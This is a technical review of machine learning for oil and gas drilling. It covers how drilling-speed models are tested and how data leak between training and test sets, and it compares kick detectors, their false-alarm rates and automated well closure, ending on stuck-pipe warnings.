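Only the nearby wells provide a strict held-out well test. The team cites a rule of thumb that counts an error of 20 to 50% as reasonable and anything above 50% as inaccurate. Even the figures in the bottom row somewhat overstate accuracy, because they come from the best of several combinations of training wells and inputs, which the team picked using the test results. A crew about to drill would have to choose a combination in advance.

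Training the network on one poorly chosen set of nearby wells produced errors above 190% on the 12¼-inch sections. The team thinks this was probably because those wells had been drilled without an under-reamer, a tool that widens the hole above the bit, whereas the test sections had been drilled with one. The network had no input that described the tool, and the user might not have spotted the problem from the usual surface readings.

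To provide such a warning, the network also predicts a range that should contain the true speed 80% of the time. The abstract reports that more than 99.6% of actual values fell inside this range, which appears to be a mistake. The article measures coverage as the difference between the intended 80% and the share actually inside the range. Its best value is 0.36 percentage points, so about 80% of values were inside. This is better than 99.6% would be, because a range meant to hold 80% of values is too wide to be informative if it holds nearly all of them.

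### Other ways for the answer to leak

Leakage means using information in training or testing that would not be available for a truly new case. A random split is one of several sources. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* gives a general rule that researchers must check any choice they base on data against data that had no part in the choice.

Data preparation often breaks this rule. Researchers usually rescale each input to between 0 and 1, and if they take the minimum and maximum from the whole dataset, the test data influence the training. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault diagnosis in bearings, lists this as a common flaw. The effect may be small. Smoothing can do more damage, because a filter centred on a given moment also averages later readings, which a live system would not yet have.

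Li, Li and Xie point out that accurate values for rock strength and pore pressure become available only after drilling, so as model inputs they are better suited to planning a similar well than to giving live advice. The models that Ambrus and colleagues trained for each formation have a milder version of this problem, because they require the exact depth of each formation boundary, which the team acknowledges may not be known in practice.

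A model can also score misleadingly well if one of its inputs was calculated partly from the drilling speed it is meant to predict. Mechanical specific energy, the work done to remove a given volume of rock, is one such input, and it would let the algorithm work backwards to the speed. It is a legitimate input when the target is something else, as in *Real-Time Well Log Prediction From Drilling Data Using Deep Learning* (2020), which used it to predict rock measurements.

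Removing outliers can also distort a score. Li, Li and Xie cite one result in which it cut the prediction error to about a tenth of its earlier value. They list faulty equipment and transmission errors as causes of outliers, but also sudden changes downhole, such as the collapse of the wellbore. If researchers remove data on those changes from the test set too, the score measures the model's performance only under normal well conditions.

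A model that retrains during drilling on the metres just completed, then predicts the next few, uses only information that the crew would have. Li, Li and Xie call this a weakened form of the held-out well test, because the new well contributes training data. It is still a fair test of short-range prediction, as long as the researcher compares the model with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the next metre will drill as fast as the last one.

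### The Volve data and a shared benchmark

Outsiders can check few of these problems because most drilling data are confidential. The main exception is Volve, an oil field about 200 km west of Stavanger. It produced around 63 million barrels between 2008 and 2016, according to *TADI* (2026), a paper on a language-model system for searching wellsite records. In June 2018 the operator, Equinor, announced that it was releasing the field's subsurface and operating data for research. Equinor's *Volve field data set* describes about 40,000 files, which are supplied "as is" and may contain errors and omissions.

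*Reference Dataset for Rate of Penetration Benchmarking* (Tunkiel, Sui and Wiktorski, 2020) turned part of this release into a common test for speed models, in response to published R² values as high as 0.996 that nobody else could verify. The benchmark has seven wells, nearly 200,000 samples and twelve shared attributes, along with fixed test scenarios and reference results from common algorithms. In one scenario, a model trains on six wells and predicts the seventh, while in another it trains on one well and predicts the other six. Each scenario runs seven times, once for each well.

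A fixed scenario helps only if researchers keep to it. In *A New Drilling Rate of Penetration Prediction Model*, Jamaluddin, Yusoff and colleagues (2026) applied three ordinary algorithms to the benchmark and got average errors of 11.7 to 13.5 m/h, which are large for wells where most speeds were below 40 m/h. They then tuned one of the three, gradient boosting, with a search method called particle swarm optimisation and reported an error of 1.2 m/h and an R² of 0.982.

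Tuning rarely removes 90% of the error on wells that a model has never seen, and test data may have influenced the tuning or training. The article states that the score guiding the search "was calculated using test data", although elsewhere it refers to a validation set. It also describes 80/20 splits in experiments that were supposed to separate whole wells. Oddly, untuned gradient boosting had almost the same error whether it trained on six wells (11.74 m/h) or one (11.78 m/h). If test samples guided the search, or if samples from the test well entered the training data, the 1.2 m/h error is weak evidence of accuracy on a new well. The 11.7 m/h figure is safer for planning, though the confusion over the split affects it too.

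Average error in metres per hour also deserves some scepticism as a measure, because cost depends largely on time, and the same error in speed changes the time more when drilling is slow. Over 100 m, drilling at 20 m/h instead of 30 m/h adds an hour and 40 minutes, while drilling at 70 m/h instead of 80 m/h adds about 11 minutes. Despite this difference, Jamaluddin and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that operators care about cost per metre, and that an error of 10 m/h matters about equally at 30 m/h and at 80 m/h.

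Data from one field can show whether a model transfers between wells drilled in similar rock for the same operator, but not whether it would work in Texas or Oman. Even for testing transfer between wells, the benchmark has only seven wells to hold out, however many samples they contain. Volve is also hard to learn from. *Real-Time Well Log Prediction From Drilling Data Using Deep Learning* describes the field as highly faulted, with diverse rock types, and found the three rock measurements it needed in only 12 of the 24 logged wells. Because the benchmark's answers are public, repeated attempts to beat the best score can also fit models to the quirks of its seven wells. Other teams have used Volve data to forecast production and, as in *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer*, to predict stuck pipe, so seemingly separate lines of research may share the peculiarities of one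 field.

### Estimating downhole measurements from the surface

Labels are much scarcer for pressure or vibration near the bit than for drilling speed. Berezowski and colleagues hoped to ease this problem in their 2026 experiment on the two Utah wells. They first trained a masked autoencoder, without labels, to fill in hidden surface readings. They then kept and froze the half of the network that summarises the readings, and trained a small additional network on labelled examples.

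The 72 versions differed in the depth of the network, the width of its internal summary, the type of cell and the share of readings hidden. For comparison, the team trained two conventional networks, an LSTM and a GRU, on the same labelled data. The best masked autoencoder had an error 19.8% lower than the GRU's but 6.4% higher than the LSTM's. Only nine of the 72 versions beat the GRU. Because the best of 72 versions was compared with a single LSTM and a single GRU, the new method's result is weaker than the 6.4% gap suggests.

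Hiding 20%, 50% or 80% of the readings made almost no difference. Berezowski and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of readings one second apart, which lets the network fill a gap from nearby readings. The same similarity makes their random split a very lenient test. Their inputs also included hole depth, which allows a network to memorise what happened at each depth in these two wells. Ambrus and colleagues left depth out of their model's inputs to avoid this kind of overfitting.

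The model predicted total mud volume, which rigs already measure at the surface. The team acknowledges in its mapping study, *Assessing the Potential of Masked Autoencoder Foundation Models in Predicting Downhole Metrics*, that mud pit volume is "not technically a downhole metric". The experiment therefore did not test the method where labels are scarce, the situation it was proposed for. The researchers suggest a better test, which is to train the autoencoder on one well and then see how few labelled examples it needs from the other.

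### From a good prediction to a faster well

A model that predicts speed accurately can still recommend the wrong settings, because its training data reflect drillers' choices. If drillers add weight whenever the rock gets harder, the data will show high weight alongside low speed, and an optimiser could wrongly recommend less weight to drill faster. In the deeper part of the Alvheim well's 12¼-inch sections, the crew held the speed to between 15 and 30 m/h, partly to steer the well and partly because of mud losses. A model trained on those sections learns the crew's limit along with the properties of the rock.

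Finding out whether a system's advice works means trying it on live wells against a comparison group. Ambrus and colleagues mention field tests in which machine-learning systems raised drilling speed by up to 33%. That figure is the best case, and they do not say in their brief summary who ran the tests or what the speeds were compared with. Without a comparison, a gain could come from softer rock, a new bit or a crew that has become familiar with the field. A stronger test would switch the advice on and off between successive lengths of pipe in the same formation, in an order fixed beforehand, and count all the time spent, including hole cleaning.

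None of the speed studies described here is a prospective field trial of that kind. Jamaluddin and colleagues conclude that their approach "resulted in a measurable increase in ROP", but they measured a smaller prediction error on historical records rather than a faster drilling rate. They list testing on live rigs as future work.

### Speed and the condition of the hole

Even a real gain in speed would not show that a well was safer. A bit that drills faster produces more rock for the mud to carry away. A 216 mm bit cuts about 12 litres of rock a minute at 20 m/h and about 37 litres at 60 m/h. If the pumps deliver 2,000 litres of mud a minute, cuttings make up at least 0.6% of the returning flow at the lower speed and 1.8% at the higher. With a mud density of 1,200 kg/m³ and a rock density of 2,600 kg/m³, the additional cuttings raise the density of the column by about 17 kg/m³. Once they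 are spread through the whole annulus of a 3,000 m vertical well, they add roughly 0.5 MPa of pressure at the bottom. The pore and fracture pressures in the earlier example were only 2 MPa apart, so tripling the speed would use up a quarter of that window.

In steeply inclined and horizontal wells, cuttings also settle on the low side of the hole. If pumping and pipe rotation do not keep them moving, they can build up around the pipe, restrict the flow of mud and eventually trap the pipe.

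Drilling speed may matter little compared with such problems, as the Alvheim well shows. Ambrus and colleagues report that the crew abandoned several sections after rock fragments packed around the pipe or the hole became unstable. Before completing one section, the crew spent eight days working the pipe up and down to clear debris. Ambrus and colleagues do not blame fast drilling for this. But drilling a 1,400 m section at 20 m/h takes 70 hours, and drilling 33% faster would save only about 17 hours, while clearing the hole took 192.

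Faster drilling can also protect a well by shortening its exposure to mud, which weakens some shales over time. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the rock, the angle of the hole and how well the mud is cleaning it. *Field-Scale Generality of the Machine Learning Models*, a thesis from the University of Stavanger, lists drilling speed as one measure of performance alongside safety, well stability and formation integrity. An optimiser includes the other measures only if its designers add them, for instance as limits on downhole pressure and on the amount of cuttings in the annulus. The standard scheme that Li, Li and Xie describe has only one target, a higher rate of penetration.

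## Detecting a kick before it becomes a blowout

A speed optimiser needs limits on downhole pressure partly to prevent kicks, which are common. *Early Kick Detection BAST Assessment* (2017), a study by the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, cites 265 kicks in 1,121 wells begun in the Gulf of Mexico between 2011 and 2015, or about one for every four wells. The consultancy Exprosoft compiled the count from weekly activity reports and warned that the count probably misses some kicks and includes some events that were not kicks.

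Crews can usually pump a small kick out of the well safely, but a kick that nobody notices is dangerous. Per Holand of Exprosoft studied losses of well control around the world from 2000 to 2014. His main finding, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Identifies Early Kick Detection to Prevent Loss of Well Control* (2017), was that most losses of control during drilling, completion and workover (later repairs to a well) happened because crews noticed the kick too late.

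### How a kick grows

Formation fluid enters faster when the pressure shortfall is larger, the rock is more permeable or the exposed interval is longer.

A gas kick also lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, which lets in more gas. Suppose one cubic metre of gas enters the 3,000 m well from the earlier example, where the mud pressure was 0.7 MPa too low. In a 216 mm hole with 127 mm pipe, the gas fills about 42 m of the annulus. If the gas weighs 200 kg/m³ and the mud it displaces weighs 1,200 kg/m³, the pressure at the bottom drops by another 0.4 MPa.

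The gas then expands as it rises. Ignoring temperature changes and real-gas effects, its volume is inversely proportional to pressure (Boyle's law), so one cubic metre at 36 MPa becomes about ten cubic metres at a depth of 300 m, where the pressure is about 3.6 MPa. Most of the expansion happens near the surface, when the crew has the least time left.

### What the crew can see

Because the well is already full, each litre of fluid that enters at the bottom pushes about a litre of mud out at the top. The crew can detect this as more mud flowing out than in, or as a gain in the volume of mud in the pits. The pit gain is the flow difference added up over time, so it takes longer to become obvious.

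If gas enters the well at a steady 100 litres a minute while the pumps deliver 2,000, the return flow rises by 5% almost at once. *Technological Transformation and Recent Advances in Early Kick Detection During Drilling Operations*, the 2026 review co-written by a well control instructor, reports that pit alarms typically sound at a gain of 10 to 20 barrels (1.6 to 3.2 m³). At this rate of inflow, the pits take 16 to 32 minutes to gain that much.

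A paddle in the return line may not register a 5% change in flow. A Coriolis meter, which calculates mass flow from the movement of a vibrating tube, can measure much smaller changes. But BSEE points out that the meter needs mud flowing through it, so it generally cannot detect a kick while the pumps are off.

The pressure wave from a kick reaches the surface long before the gas does. BSEE puts the wave's travel time at 10 to 17 seconds for depths of 10,000 to 20,000 feet (3,000 to 6,100 m). Those figures fit the speed of sound in air, but sound travels through gas-free mud at 1,200 m/s or more, so the wave would need no more than about 3 to 5 seconds. Either way, most of the delay in detecting a kick comes from waiting for a change large enough to distinguish from normal variation.

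The 2026 review describes several harmless causes for each signal:

| Signal | Usual effect of a kick | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Return flow | Rises above flow in | Pumps starting or stopping; ballooning |
| Pit volume | Rises | Mud transfers, added chemicals, rig motion |
| Standpipe pressure | Falls, sometimes after a brief rise | A hole in the pipe, worn bit nozzles, pump problems, warmer mud |
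| Mud gas | Rises once the mud reaches the surface | Recycled gas; contamination |
| Trip tank volume | The well takes less mud than expected as pipe comes out | Ballooning, warming mud, a wrong calculation |

The trip tank is a small tank that keeps the well full while the crew pulls pipe. Because it is small, it is more sensitive to changes in fluid volume than the main pits are.

Ballooning is especially hard to tell from a kick. While the pumps run, the extra friction pressure forces some mud into small fractures in the rock. When the pumps stop, the fractures close and push the mud back, so the well flows even though no formation fluid has entered. The return flow from ballooning usually tapers off, whereas the flow from a kick may increase, so software can compare the flow after each pump stop with the flow after earlier ones. This comparison takes time, and a real kick keeps growing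 while it is made.

On a floating rig, waves tilt the tanks and shift the mud level, which causes false alarms. Crews often respond by widening the alarm thresholds, but this also delays the alarm for a real kick. The mud level may also barely change during a kick if the well loses mud to one layer while gas enters from another. In oil-based mud, gas can stay dissolved until it nears the surface, which delays both its expansion and its appearance in gas readings.

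### Kicks outside drilling, and Macondo

Many alarms work best while the bit is turning and mud is circulating, but most kicks happen at other times. JPT's *Early Kick Detection* (2015) reports internal data from Shell and its partners on deepwater floating rigs. A quarter of the kicks occurred during drilling and circulating, a quarter while crews were adding pipe, and half while they were moving the string in or out of the well. Mud-pulse tools also stop transmitting when the pumps stop, so the crew loses downhole pressure readings during some of the riskiest periods.

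A well operated by Walter Oil and Gas blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in July 2013 while the crew was pulling pipe. BSEE's *Early Kick Detection*, a web page on the regulator's work, says mud was returning rapidly, but nobody acted until the well was flowing from the top of the drill pipe. BSEE first estimated the damage from the explosion and fire at $10 million, and later at about $50 million.

At Macondo, too, drilling had finished and the crew was preparing to leave the well. The national commission on the disaster concluded that the crew had neither the training nor the technology to recognise the critical signs. It said that if the crew had noticed them, they could have closed the well before oil and gas entered the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig, and prevented the blowout. A detector that worked only during active drilling would not have helped at either well.

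### Where the 30 to 50% figure comes from

The 2026 review gives a false alarm rate of 30 to 50% for fixed thresholds in complex wells, but the source it cites, a 2016 article on mud logging in the offshore Nile Delta, gives no false alarm rate. The article describes two wells, and in the first the crew dismissed a real kick. A measured rate would be a useful baseline for judging new software.

In that well, return flow and gas readings increased at a depth of 4,352 m, and the pits gained 6 barrels (about 1 m³). The crew stopped, saw no flow, closed the well and read zero on the pressure gauges, which had an error of about ±100 psi (0.7 MPa). They then drilled another 27 m, checked again and found the well flowing. Dealing with the kick and the mud losses that followed took more than 170 hours.

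The 30 to 50% figure therefore can't be traced to a measurement and isn't a reliable baseline for calculating how much a new alarm improves on an old one. The review's broader point, that frequent false alarms make crews slower to respond, is still plausible.

Some of the review's other numbers need checking. It describes a neural network that raised an alarm in 2 seconds instead of 160 and gives the reduction as 87.5%, but those times imply almost 99%. It also reports an F-measure of 0.098 for a decision tree with a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 0.972, when the correct value is 0.98.

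### How software reads the signals

A classifier is a supervised model that sorts readings into "kick" and "normal". Engineers often give it raw readings and rates of change, such as how fast pit volume is growing and standpipe pressure is falling. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The review reports that a 2025 gradient-boosting model had a recall of 94.1% and warned 10 to 12.5 minutes before conventional threshold alarms.

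A model's lead time depends heavily on the alarm it is compared with. In the example with an inflow of 100 litres a minute, lowering the pit threshold from 10 barrels to 5 would give a warning eight minutes earlier without any machine learning, but it would also cause more false alarms. A fair comparison would set the model and the pit alarm to the same false alarm rate before checking which one gives a warning first.

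Data preparation can also make a classifier look more precise than it would be in use. The decision tree with 98.9% precision comes from a 2018 study that condensed more than a million readings to about 122,000 because kicks were so rare among them. If the researchers discarded mostly normal readings, the tree's precision on the full record would be about 92% or less.

Sequence models use the order of readings. The most common is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes readings one time step at a time and carries a summary forward. Adjustable gates control how much of the old summary is kept and how much new information is added. This helps the network distinguish a brief pressure spike, such as one caused by adding pipe, from a slow decline over 15 minutes.

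Anomaly detectors avoid the shortage of labelled kicks because they don't need any for training. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. But a new type of rock, a repaired pump or a change of mud can also cause abnormal readings, and developers still need real kicks to find out how many the detector misses. The review reports that such detectors gave 31% fewer false kick alarms and warned up to 100 minutes before drillers intervened, but it cites no study for either number.

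Physics-based hybrids start with a hydraulic model of the well. The model predicts flow and pressure from the pump rate, the mud properties and the shape of the hole, and the software compares these predictions with the sensors. Many use a Kalman filter, which corrects each prediction by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K, the weight given to the meter reading, is close to 1 when the sensor is reliable and close to 0 when it is noisy. If the model predicts a return flow of 2,000 litres a minute, the meter reads 2,100 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 2,030. Readings that stay above or below the predictions suggest inflow, a loss of mud or an error in the model. A Bayesian network can then combine that evidence with other signs, such as pit gain, to estimate the probability of a kick.

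### Tests on simulators and in laboratories

*DataDRILL* (Arifeen, Petrovski and colleagues, 2024) addresses the lack of public kick data with two public datasets from a drillship training simulator, one for predicting formation pressure and one for detecting kicks. The kick dataset contains 2,338 samples of 28 variables from about 15 minutes of simulated drilling.

It contains only one kick, which is easy to detect. The bit enters a gas layer at 12,650 feet (3,856 m), where the pore pressure exceeds the mud pressure by 8.4 MPa, 12 times the shortfall in the earlier example. The return flow indicator rises from 51% to 64% before the pit volume changes. After another foot and a half of drilling, the indicator reads 100% and the pits have gained 5.9 barrels. Pump pressure rises slightly, so a detection rule that requires it to fall would miss this kick.

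To check that the data were usable, the team trained a simple anomaly detector on samples from before the kick and tested it on samples from after it. The reconstruction error exceeded the alarm threshold after the kick, but the test contained no new normal samples, so it could not measure false alarms. Every test sample also came from deeper in the well than the training samples. Because bit depth is one of the variables, the detector may have reacted partly to the change in depth. DataDRILL is useful for teaching and for checking that code runs, but one simulated kick cannot show whether a detector works on a rig.

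Abdul-Ameer (2023), in *Machine Learning Methods for Kick Detection*, used another simulator, OpenLab, and scored models by whether they caught each kick in time rather than by how many samples they classified correctly. A neural network detected 11 of 13 test kicks with a 10-second threshold, but it scored only 46% on data without kicks. A decision tree scored 100% on that data and matched the neural network's best detection rate of 85%. On those figures, the decision tree would make the better alarm, although the thesis gives more prominence to the neural network.

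Laboratory work has concentrated on new sensors. Gas in mud slows and weakens sound, and the 2026 review cites laboratory studies in which low-frequency waves revealed gas up to 29.2 minutes before conventional pit monitoring did. In a real well, rock cuttings scatter the sound, and the method depends on gas bubbles, which may be absent while the gas is dissolved in oil-based mud. The lead could therefore shrink or disappear in the field.

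### Tests in full-size wells

*Machine learning for deepwater drilling* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with simulated gas kicks in a pilot-scale test well. The researchers ran 108 tests and combined surface readings with data from acoustic sensors on the riser section and pressure gauges downhole. Of the four algorithms they compared, an LSTM performed best. It sorted the test data into six risk levels with 91.6% accuracy and an average recall of 0.92, and its detection delay was 2 to 7 seconds.

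Those results are good for an early warning system, but false alarms remain a problem. Recall for the lowest level, Risk 0, was also 0.92. If Risk 0 means normal conditions, the model assigned 8% of normal samples to a higher risk level. Many of these may have been only one level too high, which a crew might tolerate on a coloured display but not if each one set off a siren.

Much the same team had already tried an LSTM on records from real deepwater wells. *Field data analysis and risk assessment of gas kick* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported 87% accuracy and, in several cases, earlier detection than the tank-volume method. The team defined the risk levels by rules based on excess return flow, volume gained and kick duration. A network given the same flow and volume readings can score well partly by reproducing those rules, so the accuracy may overstate how well it recognises kicks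 that the rules would miss.

Louisiana State University and two companies, Blade Energy Partners and Intellicess, ran the most thorough of the more recent tests. They injected gas into the bottom of a 5,163-foot (1,574 m) test well, as described in Oil & Gas Journal's *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* (2026). Their system has three parts. The first checks the rig data for sudden changes and estimates the probability of a kick, the second estimates the inflow using a physical model and a Kalman filter, and the third is a fibre-optic cable that tracks the gas as it rises.

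The physical model alone detected the gas about ten minutes after injection began but later raised several false alarms. The combined system raised far fewer. The team also tested the combined system on 19 scenarios from earlier experiments and a drilling simulator, with both water-based and synthetic mud, and it missed no kicks.

Oil & Gas Journal gives no false alarm rate for the combined system. The system was compared with its own components, not with the alarms rigs already use. During the injection test, the pump ran at a constant rate in a finished well, without drilling, cuttings or waves. The fibre-optic cable is also not standard equipment in wells still being drilled. The results justify a trial on a working rig, but the developers have not yet shown that the system works under those conditions.

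### What a 1% false alarm rate means on a rig

In its cost estimates, BSEE assumed that a shallow-water well takes 60 days to drill, which is 86,400 one-minute windows. Suppose a single kick fills ten of those windows, and a detector has 92% recall and wrongly flags 1% of normal windows.

- Kick windows flagged: 0.92 × 10 ≈ 9
- Normal windows flagged: 0.01 × 86,390 ≈ 864, or about 14 a day
- Share of flagged windows that are real: 9.2 ÷ (9.2 + 863.9) ≈ 1%

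A false alarm rate of 1% is low compared with several published results. The review cites a support vector machine, a type of classifier, with a rate of 3.5%, which would produce about 50 false alarms a day on one-minute windows. If the pilot-scale model's 8% applied to every normal minute, there would be about 115 a day. The example also favors the detector by assuming a kick in every well. At the Gulf of Mexico average of about one kick for every four wells, the detector would flag more than 3,600 normal windows for each kick, and only about one flagged window in 400 would contain a kick.

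A driller doesn't experience each minute as a separate alarm, so it makes sense to group consecutive flagged windows into events. The nine or so windows from the kick then become one true alarm. The number of false alarms depends on how the 864 windows cluster:

| Length of each false alarm | False alarms in 60 days | Per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 864 | 14.4 | 0.1% |
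| 3 minutes | 288 | 4.8 | 0.3% |
| 12 minutes | 72 | 1.2 | 1.4% |

Grouping alarms into events makes the workload look more manageable, but it can lower precision because all the correct alarms during a kick then count as one. It can also hide late detection. A detector that flags only the last minute of a ten-minute kick has a recall of 10% by window and 100% by event, although the crew has lost nine minutes.

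Developers can suppress isolated errors by requiring three flagged windows in a row, but this would delay real alarms by two minutes. Errors are not independent, because starting a pump can disturb the readings for several minutes. The rule would therefore remove far fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, in which case the chance of three together would be one in a million and the whole well would probably have no false alarms.

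A useful test report would give the number of false alarms per day of rig operation, the share of kicks detected and the volume of fluid that had entered the well by the time of the alarm. It would give each figure separately for drilling, adding pipe and moving the drill string.

### Field trials of commercial detectors

Shell, the equipment maker National Oilwell Varco and the drilling contractor Noble ran one of the few live trials with published results. They tested their own system on a Noble rig in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. It had separate alarms for drilling, adding pipe and moving the string, and a pop-up display showed the driller the flow pattern from the last five connections.

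The system detected one kick during the trial, within days of installation. JPT reports false alarms of "35% for kicks and 65% fluid losses". These figures add up to 100%, so they may show how the false alarms were split between the two types rather than how often they occurred. The companies believed that stopping and starting the pumps caused most of the false alarms, the same problem they had set out to fix. A trial with one detected kick is too small to estimate how many kicks the system would miss.

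Managed pressure drilling gives better results. A seal closes the top of the annulus, and an adjustable valve, the choke, controls the pressure of the returning mud. A manager at the service company Weatherford told JPT that conventional equipment normally cannot detect kicks smaller than 10 barrels, while the company's system can detect kicks of less than one barrel. In Canada it detected an inflow of 19 gallons (72 litres). Weatherford sells the system, and a single success does not show how often it fails, but closing the annulus removes some causes of uncertainty because it allows precise flow measurement and reduces ballooning.

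BSEE's *Evaluation of Automated Well Safety and Early Kick Detection Technologies* (2015), prepared by contractors for the regulator, provides broader but less direct evidence. Its analysis of onshore wells in Texas linked managed pressure drilling with fewer losses of well control. Companies choose which wells to drill this way, so differences between the wells or the crews could explain some of the effect. The report also estimates from Norwegian data that early detection and automated response could prevent or mitigate the immediate causes of 54% of kicks, but it did not measure whether they did. Engineers from Blade, which later helped develop the 2026 system, worked on the report.

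None of these accounts describes an independent validation of a commercial detector. When BSEE reviewed commercial products in 2017, it relied mostly on the manufacturers' descriptions and noted that it had not fully verified them. It concluded that better detectors were available and feasible. It also asked what the smallest inflow a system can detect is and how soon the system can detect it, which a comparative test would need to answer. BSEE still lists the next step, its director's decision on whether to continue the process, as pending.

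### When software may close the well

A detector that closes the well itself has to be more accurate than one that only warns the driller. OGV Energy's *Automated Well Control*, a promotional article, describes a system that positions the drill string so that the blowout preventer can close around it, stops the rotation and the pumps, and closes the preventer without waiting for the driller. The 2026 review cites research in which automated well control reduced the volume of inflow by more than 80% compared with manual methods. A smaller kick is easier to remove, so closing the well faster improves safety.

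Closing a well needlessly also creates risks. When the pumps stop, the friction pressure disappears, which in the earlier example was all that kept formation fluid out. Pipe left still can get stuck, and cuttings settle around it. Ballooning can leave pressure under the closed preventer that looks like a kick. If the crew responds with heavier mud, the added pressure may fracture the rock and mud may escape into it, which can cause a real kick.

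A simple calculation shows how reliable the alarm has to be. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, B the average benefit of closing at once on a real kick instead of waiting for the driller to check, and C the loss from a needless closure. Automatic closure is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). Suppose a needless closure loses the equivalent of six hours and closing at once on a real kick saves the equivalent of 60 hours on average, including an allowance for rare disasters. The threshold for p is then 6 ÷ 66, or about 9%.

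With these invented costs, the system could raise at most ten false alarms for every real kick. At about one kick per four 60-day wells, that limit is about one false alarm every 25 days. The detector in the worked example raises more than one false alarm a day, even when its errors come in 12-minute runs. The threshold would be lower if a blowout were estimated to cost more, and higher for a well with a narrow pressure window, where a needless closure does more harm.

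The system also has to detect when its data are poor. The 2026 review warns that one faulty component could trigger an unnecessary closure, so the decision should not depend on a single flow meter. The Louisiana team's software displays a notice when data are missing or late and adjusts its thresholds, but it only advises the crew.

In managed pressure drilling, software can respond to a suspected kick by tightening the choke to raise the pressure in the well, then relax it if the alarm proves false. This is easier to reverse than closing the blowout preventer, and the pumps keep running while the crew checks, but too much pressure can still fracture the rock. BSEE's 2015 evaluation recommended considering this method as a supplement to standard well control, not a replacement for it. In the contractors' failure analysis, the automated controls posed only a minor risk. The greatest risks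 came from the pressure relief system, valves and piping, whose design varies from rig to rig.

In a 2024 industry survey reported by Oil & Gas Journal, only 28% of respondents had access to any form of automated response to a well control event. OGV Energy notes that the driller can intervene in the system it describes, but the driller could prevent a needless closure only by recognising the false alarm before the sequence finished.

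## Warning of stuck pipe, fluid losses and unstable wellbores

Closing a well can leave the pipe stuck, but pipe also gets stuck during ordinary drilling and while the crew moves the string in or out. Stuck pipe poses little direct threat to workers, but it is expensive. D'Amicis, Pagani and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck pipe prediction from rare events in oil drilling operations*, attribute about 25% of non-productive time to it. *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer* puts the share at 25% or more, but both articles cite the same 2012 conference paper, so the two figures are not independent.

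### How pipe gets stuck

In differential sticking, mud pressure pins the pipe to the wall of the hole where the rock is permeable and its pore pressure is much lower. If the pressure difference is 5 MPa and the pipe touches the wall along a strip 5 cm wide and 10 m long, the sideways force is 5 MPa × 0.5 m², or 2.5 million newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the rig must pull with an extra 0.5 million newtons, about the weight of 51 tonnes. Solids from the mud build up around the pipe while it stands still and increase the contact area, so sticking often occurs when the crew stops to add pipe.

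Cuttings that build up because of poor hole cleaning can also trap the pipe. JPT's *Machine Learning Aids Early Detection of Stuck Pipe in Extended Reach Wells* defines a pack-off as a blockage of the annulus by cuttings or by rock fallen from the walls. A collapsing wall can therefore trap the pipe in much the same way, often with less warning.

The shape of the hole can also make the pipe stick, when a stiff or wide part of the string meets a bend or a narrow stretch. *Maximizing the Value of Geothermal Data for Reducing Drilling Risks* (Montes, Ashok and van Oort, 2025) describes such a case at Utah FORGE, a geothermal research site. A very rigid set of tools jammed at a sharp local curve while the crew was lowering it. Mud still circulated freely, which made a pack-off unlikely, and more flexible tools passed through after the crew reamed the interval.

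| Problem | Hook load | Torque | Standpipe pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure difference | Extra pull needed after connections | Rises | Often normal, since mud still circulates |
| Poor hole cleaning | Extra pull needed; reads low if the string rests on debris | Erratic | Rises or spikes |
| Collapsing wall | Extra pull needed | Erratic or rising | Rises suddenly if rock blocks the annulus |
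| Hole geometry | Changes quickly at the tight spot | May spike while drilling | Often normal |
| Lost circulation | May rise slightly, as a lower mud level gives less buoyancy | Little direct effect | Often falls |

Real incidents don't fit the table neatly. In data on 20 incidents, D'Amicis and colleagues found earlier hook load anomalies in 50%, torque or rotation problems in 30% and pressure problems in 15%. *Stuck-Pipe Prediction by Use of Automated Real-Time Modeling and Data Analysis*, a 2017 paper distributed by the service company Weatherford, likewise found no single leading indicator. An alarm that doesn't identify the cause may be of limited help because remedies for different causes can conflict. Lighter mud, for example, reduces the force in differential sticking but gives a weak wall less support.

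### Lost mud and collapsing walls

Mud escapes when its pressure fractures the rock or when the bit reaches fractures that are already open. Less mud then returns than the pumps deliver, and the level in the pits falls. The wellbore wall becomes unstable when the mud pressure is too low to support it or when shale reacts with water in the mud. The crew may notice tight spots, erratic torque, pressure spikes and cavings, which are pieces of the wall that come up with the cuttings.

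One of these problems can lead to another. Montes and colleagues explain that heavy mud next to low-pressure rock favours both severe losses and differential sticking. If so much mud escapes that none returns to the surface, the mud level in the annulus drops and weak rock may cave in. In the 3,000 m well from the earlier examples, a 200 m drop would lower the pressure in the mud below by about 2.4 MPa, more than the 2 MPa difference between the pore and fracture pressures.

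Researchers have studied fluid losses less systematically than stuck pipe. Montes and colleagues knew of no dedicated review of models for predicting losses, but they list seven models published between 2020 and 2024. The list shows only two using pore and fracture pressures, even though losses depend directly on how much pressure the rock can withstand. Five give no level of risk, which a crew would need when choosing between slowing down and stopping to circulate. Two had a precision or recall below 0.8. The list doesn't show how each team divided its data into training and test sets, so the better scores of the others may not carry over to new wells.

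The studies described below treat collapse mainly as a cause of stuck pipe and have no separate alarm for it.

### Learning from incidents or from normal drilling

A classifier learns to distinguish readings taken shortly before past incidents from readings taken at other times. *Semi-Supervised Approach for Early Stuck Sign Detection in Drilling Operations* (Hernandez-Matamoros, Sugawara and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier from 2021 that two of the paper's authors had helped to develop. It converts the readings into images. For instance, one image plots the last two hours of hook load against bit depth, and another plots the preceding week over the same stretch of hole. The network can then detect when the pipe has become harder to move at a depth it passed easily before. The classifier detected early signs of sticking in three of six test incidents.

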